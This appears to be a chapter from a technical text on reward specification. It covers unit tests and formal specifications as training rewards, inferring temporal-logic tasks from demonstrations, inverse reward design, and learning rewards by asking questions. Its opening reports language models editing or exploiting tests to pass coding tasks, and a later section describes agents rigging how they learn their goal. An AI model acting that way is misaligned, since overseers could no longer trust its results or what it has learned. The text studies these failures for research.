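Developers now use automatic checks as rewards when they train language models. A model that writes code can be rewarded when its program passes unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A model that writes formal proofs can be rewarded when a proof checker accepts them. These checks make far fewer mistakes than a robot's camera, but they are still specifications that someone had to write.

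Tests cover only some of the possible inputs. A program that recognises those inputs and returns the expected outputs passes without solving the problem, and a model that can edit the tests can also pass by changing them.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how readily models do such things. The tests in its coding tasks conflict with the written description, so a model can pass only by exploiting the tests. Leading models often passed, and stronger models generally did so more often. This doesn't show how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, which have an honest solution. A model might also treat the tests as what the user really wants, unless its instructions rule this out. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones, but the results give no reason to expect that greater ability alone will solve the problem.

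A formal specification can cover every possible input, which makes it harder to game than a list of tests. But it has to describe what the program should do rather than what it actually does. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave language models a written requirement along with a program that didn't meet it. A faithful specification would make the verification fail, exposing the fault. For every model tested, including GPT-5.5, only about a quarter of the specifications were correct. A failed verification alone did not make a specification count as correct, because many failed for unrelated reasons.

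Specifications that researchers prepare as reference answers contain errors too. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one of the researchers compared 300 reference problems in the language Lean with their English descriptions. The reviewer recorded an error only after finding a test case that exposed it and writing a corrected version, and confirmed errors in 22 problems (7.3%). Because this rule was strict and only one person checked the problems, the review probably missed some errors. If these specifications were used to compute training rewards, a model could earn a reward for meeting a wrong specification, or lose one for a program that matched the English description.

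The 7.3% applies to program specifications, and the rate for mathematical theorems could be quite different, but the same kinds of error are possible. A proof checker establishes that a proof is valid for the formal statement, not that the statement means the same as its English source. If someone accidentally writes contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, and a model can earn its reward without proving the intended theorem. Notation can also be misleading. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a theorem that looks like the intended one may be much easier to prove, or false.

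### What a designer can do with a formula

Despite all these errors, one argument for formal specifications is that designers can inspect them. A designer can read a formula, test it on examples, check it for vacuous satisfaction and correct it. Of these steps, reading has the weakest evidence that it works. Trained people explain most short formulas correctly, but the capture-the-flag study shows how hard it is to predict everything a formula allows.

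Automatic checks for empty satisfaction catch only one kind of error. In the NeuroNL2LTL study, most of the formulas that passed checks of this sort still had the wrong meaning.

Logic gives some support to the claim that formulas are easier to correct. If a designer adds □¬broken to a formula with "and", every run that satisfies the new formula also satisfied the old one, so the correction can't open a new loophole, though it may still lead the robot to one that was already there. Adding a penalty for broken glass to an ordinary reward has no such guarantee, because a large enough penalty can make staying at the door the robot's best option.

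Testing on examples has the best experimental support. Trained students got 21–25% of formulas wrong when writing them, but misjudged only 2–3% of individual runs. A designer who judges runs against their own intention doesn't have to understand the formula. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user labels example runs as acceptable or not, and a program finds the intended formula by using the labels to rule out candidates. The examples can be limited to runs that are possible in the robot's environment.

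If each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten answers are enough to choose among about 1,000 formulas. But a user who gives the wrong answer 5% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting all ten right, so the program would need to repeat some questions or allow for mistakes.

Tests can also help people who write specifications. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students each completed six verification tasks, three by hand and three with a tool based on a language model. The code came with tests that would pass only if the specification was right. The students succeeded more often and worked faster with the tool. The study was very small and relied on someone having already written good tests.

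Designers can test ordinary rewards on examples too. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) each studied 11 practitioners who used a score for how well a reward function's ranking of behaviour matches a person's preferences. Formulas make such testing easier because each run either satisfies a formula or does not, so a program can search for runs that satisfy only one of two candidate formulas.

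Examples can even reveal a missing proposition if the user sees the run and not just its labels. Suppose the user accepts a video of the robot going around the glassware and rejects one of it driving through. If both runs have the same labels, no formula over the existing propositions can fit both answers, so the program can report that a proposition is missing. But this works only when the video shows the relevant difference. In the reward-design study, people's ratings of task completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score for tabletop tasks such as pressing a button. For care tasks the correlation was only 0.36, partly because the raters could not see how hard the robot was pressing.

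## Inferring the intended task from specifications, demonstrations and preferences

All the methods above take the designer's formula or reward as final, so any mistake in it becomes part of the robot's goal. The alternative is to treat what the designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, and to weigh the task as written against other tasks that would explain the same evidence. In April 2017, Littman and colleagues listed as future work the learning of task specifications through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. By the end of that year, two groups had published methods for inferring formulas from behaviour, and a third had applied similar reasoning to hand-written rewards.

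### From five demonstrations to a formula

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot in a grid world with yellow charging tiles, red lava, blue water and brown drying tiles. The robot already has a formula specifying that it must reach a charger without touching lava. Its operator also wants it not to recharge while wet, and shows this with five demonstrations.

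Their program chooses from a list of candidate formulas about runs of a fixed length. For each candidate it needs two numbers: p, the share of the n demonstrations that satisfy the formula, and q, the probability that random actions would satisfy it. If p is at least q, the candidate's weight is

(p/q)^(np) × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))^(n(1 − p))

and otherwise it is zero. This comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which here means assuming nothing about the demonstrator except how often they succeed. Among successful runs, the relative probabilities stay the same as under random actions, and likewise among failed runs.

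Suppose five demonstrations in the storeroom all satisfy both ◇box and ◇box ∧ □¬wet. If random wandering satisfies the first formula half the time and the second a tenth of the time, their weights are 2⁵ = 32 and 10⁵ = 100,000. If the demonstrator slips onto a wet tile in one of the five runs, the second formula's weight falls to 8⁴ × (0.2/0.9), or about 910. This is still higher than the first formula's 32, so the method tolerates an occasional failed demonstration.

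When two formulas accept the same demonstrations, the one that random actions satisfy less often always has the higher weight. If the program could choose any set of runs, it would therefore choose the set that contains only the five demonstrations. Limiting it to a list of candidate formulas prevents this, so the result depends heavily on who writes the list and how.

The same property speeds up the search. Calculating q is slow, but if one formula implies another and both accept the same demonstrations, the program needs q only for the stronger one. It therefore orders the candidates by implication, starts from "false", and skips any formula that accepts no more demonstrations than one of its immediate predecessors. In the experiment, it calculated q for 172 of 930 candidates and finished in about 95 seconds. It found exactly the intended rule: whenever the robot recharges after being in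 water, it must have stayed out of the water since it last visited a drying tile.

This was one task in one small grid, with a list that contained the right answer. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) later adapted the method to a model in which the demonstrator can't foresee how chance events will turn out. It also reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial in the length of the episode.

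### Why formulas are safer to combine

The robot now has two formulas, the one it started with and the one it inferred. Joining them with "and" gives a reward of 1 only to runs that satisfy both, so the robot can't make up for breaking one rule by doing well on the other.

Adding two rewards allows this. Suppose one reward gives 1 for recharging, another gives −0.5 for recharging while wet, and the discount factor γ is 0.69. A wet robot next to a charger earns 0.5 by recharging at once. Drying off first takes two extra steps, which reduces the reward to 0.69², or about 0.48, so the robot recharges wet. A larger penalty would fix this case, but someone would have to choose its size.

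Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also show that a single inferred reward can fail in a new layout. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward for recharging and avoiding lava. With γ = 0.69, an agent that maximised this reward behaved correctly in the original grid. When they removed one charging tile, the best route under the same reward went through lava.

Joining the formulas with "and" also has a drawback. If no run can satisfy both, every policy earns zero reward and the robot has nothing to guide it. This doesn't happen in their grid, where some runs satisfy both. An inferred formula can also be wrong, and combining it with a correct one doesn't fix the error.

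### Simple explanations and strict ones

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, look for short formulas that explain behaviour well. They measure fit by violation cost, the fewest steps one would have to delete from a run for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. A formula fits well if the demonstrator's violation cost is much lower than that of random actions. An evolutionary search returns the formulas that no other formula beats on both fit and length.

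One of their tests shows why an agent's intentions are hard to infer from results. The agent's goal is to be in a good state at all times, □good, but its only useful action works 1% of the time. In three demonstrations of ten steps each, it reached the good state once. When the search used only the states visited, it returned the impossible formula □false in 18 of 20 runs and □good in the other two. When it also used the agent's actions, it returned □good in all 20.

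In the other test, a vacuum-cleaning robot followed the formula □((○vacuum) U clean), which requires it to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. In all 20 runs, the search instead returned □clean and □◇clean, although the room was still dirty at the end of every demonstration. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that these formulas are better descriptions because they are shorter and produce the same behaviour. But if a robot also has a mop, only the original formula requires it to vacuum.

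Each run of the action-based search took about nine hours in this 77-state environment, and the method requires known transition probabilities. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that an ordinary reward could express both tasks, and that inverse reinforcement learning would probably find such a reward faster.

In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), Shah, Kamath and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach and favoured strict formulas. They restricted the candidate formulas to a template with three parts: conditions that must always hold, subtasks that the robot must complete, and pairs of subtasks that it must complete in a given order. The program only has to choose which of these to include. It starts with a prior probability for each formula and updates that probability after each demonstration.

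Each condition in the formula doubles the likelihood of a demonstration that satisfies the formula, because a run is less likely to satisfy ten conditions by accident than to satisfy two. One demonstration that violates the formula cancels the support of four that satisfy it.

This rule can turn habits into requirements. Suppose someone lays a dinner table five times and puts down the plate before the fork each time. Each demonstration doubles the support for requiring that order, so after five the evidence favours it by 32 to 1. Shah and colleagues call these "extra" orderings and note that they make the robot stricter than necessary without making its behaviour incorrect. The robot could still get stuck if the forks arrive before the plates.

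They tested the method on simulated navigation and on a real dinner-table task, where the specification covers which objects the table needs, their positions and the order of placement. The inferred formulas were more than 90% similar to the true ones, measured as the number of conditions the two formulas share divided by the number that appear in either. That is a good result from successful demonstrations alone, but a formula missing two of 20 true conditions would score 90% however important those two are. The method also assumes that someone has supplied all the propositions and a correct labelling function. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2023) extended it to learn from unacceptable examples as well.

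### Inverse reward design

A reward function written by a designer is also evidence of the task they intended. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a designer picks a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. The written reward is then a proxy for the true one and provides information only about situations that occur in that training environment.

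Let w be a candidate for the true reward and w̃ the proxy. Let V(w̃, w) be the average true reward, according to w, that a robot following w̃ would earn in the training environment. The probability that the designer writes w̃ is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · V(w̃, w))

where a larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · V(w̃, w)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · V) over all the proxies the designer could have written. It lowers the probability of true rewards under which almost any proxy would have done well, because the choice of w̃ is only weak evidence for them. The robot has to know the training environment, the available proxies and how an agent would behave under each, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains.

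In their main example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training map has no lava, so she doesn't think about it, but the robot later encounters it. Suppose the true reward for a lava tile is −1, 0 or +1, with equal prior probability. No route in the training map touches lava, so V and Z are the same for all three candidates. Each therefore keeps its probability of one third, whatever value Alice's proxy assigns to lava.

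Now suppose that reaching the target earns 1 and each step costs 0.05. A direct route takes 6 steps and crosses two lava tiles, while a detour takes 10 steps and crosses none:

| Route | Lava = −1 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +1 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −1.3 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 | −1.3 |
| Detour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Maximising the average of the candidate reward functions amounts to using a single reward again, so the robot still walks through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the candidates, which is the detour.

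Worst-case planning depends on where the designer sets zero reward. If one option scores zero under every candidate reward function, the robot will choose it unless another option scores above zero under all of them. In the reported tests, setting zero at the average behaviour in the training map worked best, which means the robot acts as it did in training by default.

"Inverse Reward Design" compared how often robots entered lava when they followed the proxy reward literally and when they used inverse reward design. In the simplest test, where the robot had a detector for each terrain, inverse reward design reliably avoided lava. It also helped when one of two sensors that had agreed in training mistook lava for the target and the other did not. The robot then went to a target that both sensors recognised.

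In the harder test, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw sensor values per tile. Alice's proxy came from a linear fit to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. Inverse reward design did nearly as well as in the simple test, because many other linear rewards fit the training map equally well and some of them penalise lava. All methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each tile into one of the three known terrains, because it could label lava as a target before the robot did any reasoning.

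Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They expect the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

The assumption about designers is also doubtful. The experiments used proxies that the researchers generated, not ones that people had written. A low β allows for mistakes but treats them as random, whereas the experts in Booth and colleagues' study tended to make the same mistake of grading each situation separately. A robot whose model of designers omits this mistake could draw confident but false conclusions from it.

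### When the evidence fits several tasks

Demonstrations often fit many formulas, as can a single English command. Preferring short formulas or strict ones is reasonable, but either preference comes from the researchers, not the data. A robot can instead keep every formula that fits and act cautiously, as in inverse reward design, or ask questions to tell the candidates apart.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* infers a temporal formula by asking the user a small number of questions. The program keeps a list of all formulas up to a given size that fit the user's answers so far. It compares its current best guess with another formula from the list, searches for a run that one formula accepts and the other rejects, and asks the user whether that run is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one of the two. If no such run exists, the formulas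 are equivalent, and the program drops the second one without asking.

With a simulated user, the program identified all 36 target formulas in every trial. It needed an average of 16.2 labelled runs when a run could be any sequence of events, and 12.5 when it could show only runs that were possible in one of four simulated environments. Both figures include ten initial examples. For the longest formulas, it generated about 3.9 million candidates and needed about 21 labels, roughly the number needed if each label eliminated half the remaining candidates.

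The simulated user never made a mistake, but a real one might. The program permanently discards any formula that conflicts with an answer, so one wrong answer would eliminate the right formula.

Asking questions also can't distinguish between formulas that are true of the same possible runs. In a taxi environment, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver them" are two such formulas, because the taxi can't deliver anyone it hasn't picked up. The program may return either. In a city where a second taxi could make the delivery, a run could satisfy the first formula but not the second. Formulas are used partly because they can be reused in new environments, so the questions should also include runs from environments where the robot might work later.

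### When the right task is not on the list

Asking questions and acting cautiously help only if the right formula is among the candidates. Shah and colleagues' template, for example, can't express "keep visiting both offices". Inverse reward design has the same weakness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described by its colour values, where probably no linear reward comes close to the true one.

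The active-learning study measured the effect of wrong answers from a simulated user to general questions, such as whether something required was missing. Wrong answers did no lasting harm when the program used the answers only to decide which candidate formulas to compare first. When it used them to rule out candidates, wrong answers reduced its success rate from 100% to 74% on arbitrary runs and to 54% in the simulated environments. The wrong formulas it returned still fitted every label the user had given.

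Testing a learned formula on random runs may not reveal that it is wrong. A version of the program that compared only three rival formulas in each round asked slightly fewer questions but often stopped at the wrong formula. With arbitrary runs, 60 random tests exposed all 44 of these failures, but in the simulated environments, 300 tests exposed only 21 of 135. The wrong formulas that escaped detection disagreed with the right ones on at most 0.2% of random runs, but a robot that optimises for such a formula may seek out exactly those runs.

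A longer list of candidate formulas can remedy this, but it soon takes much more memory. In one test, allowing one more symbol raised the number of candidates from about 5 million to 31 million and the memory needed to 3.4 gigabytes. A program can also report failure when no candidate fits the labels, but only if it treats the labels as exact, because a method that tolerates mistakes can always find a formula that fits best, however poorly.

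### Learning a goal while pursuing it

A robot that asks questions while it works may have a reason to prefer certain answers. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues illustrate this in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever the parent says. Success as a banker gives a reward of 10, and success as a doctor gives 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who maximises reward asks the mother. The child still asks her if doing so carries a penalty of 1, because that leaves 9 rather than 1, even though the penalty makes asking her the worse choice whichever career is right.

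Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it will learn on average. An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play White or Black at chess, and beforehand the agent can swap its reward for winning for a reward for losing. The chance of being rewarded for a White win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

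The stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the right reward is a fixed fact about the environment and the agent's actions only provide evidence about it. The child's questions meet this condition if the parents are certain to agree.

They tested the career example in a small grid. The agent started between the money and a stethoscope, with the father nearby and the mother farther away, and each step gave a reward of −0.1. The standard agent gave the two careers equal weight until it received an answer, then adopted that answer. The researchers defined the mother's answer as correct.

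| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Its true reward | Reward of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", known in advance | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", known in advance | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and unknown | Asks the father because he is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, but unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

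In the second row, the agent can predict that either parent would say "doctor". But only an answer it has heard counts, so the agent keeps a half share in the banker's reward by not asking.

The counterfactual agent instead maximises the reward it would have learned by following a default policy fixed by the designer, in this case walking straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues compare this with telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written down and put in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can write its own note, but that doesn't change what the person would have written.

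This construction can make any learning process uninfluenceable, but the designer must define in advance what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) offers at least one design principle against each type of tampering it identifies, but notes that these principles don't settle how to specify a good reward.

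A simpler precaution is to finish learning the task before acting on it. The active-learning program does this, and it chooses its questions only to distinguish between candidate tasks, so it gets no benefit from inferring an easier one. But the user can't correct the robot once it has started work.

Inverse reward design is also fairly safe in its basic form, because the designer has already written the proxy reward and the robot can't change it. The follow-up questions would make the robot less timid, but they bring back the risk. They are harmless if the robot treats each answer as evidence about a fixed goal and correctly accounts for how its wording affects the answer. If it can predict that a leading question will get a "yes" and still counts that "yes" as evidence, it can choose questions that steer it towards whichever goal is easiest to achieve.
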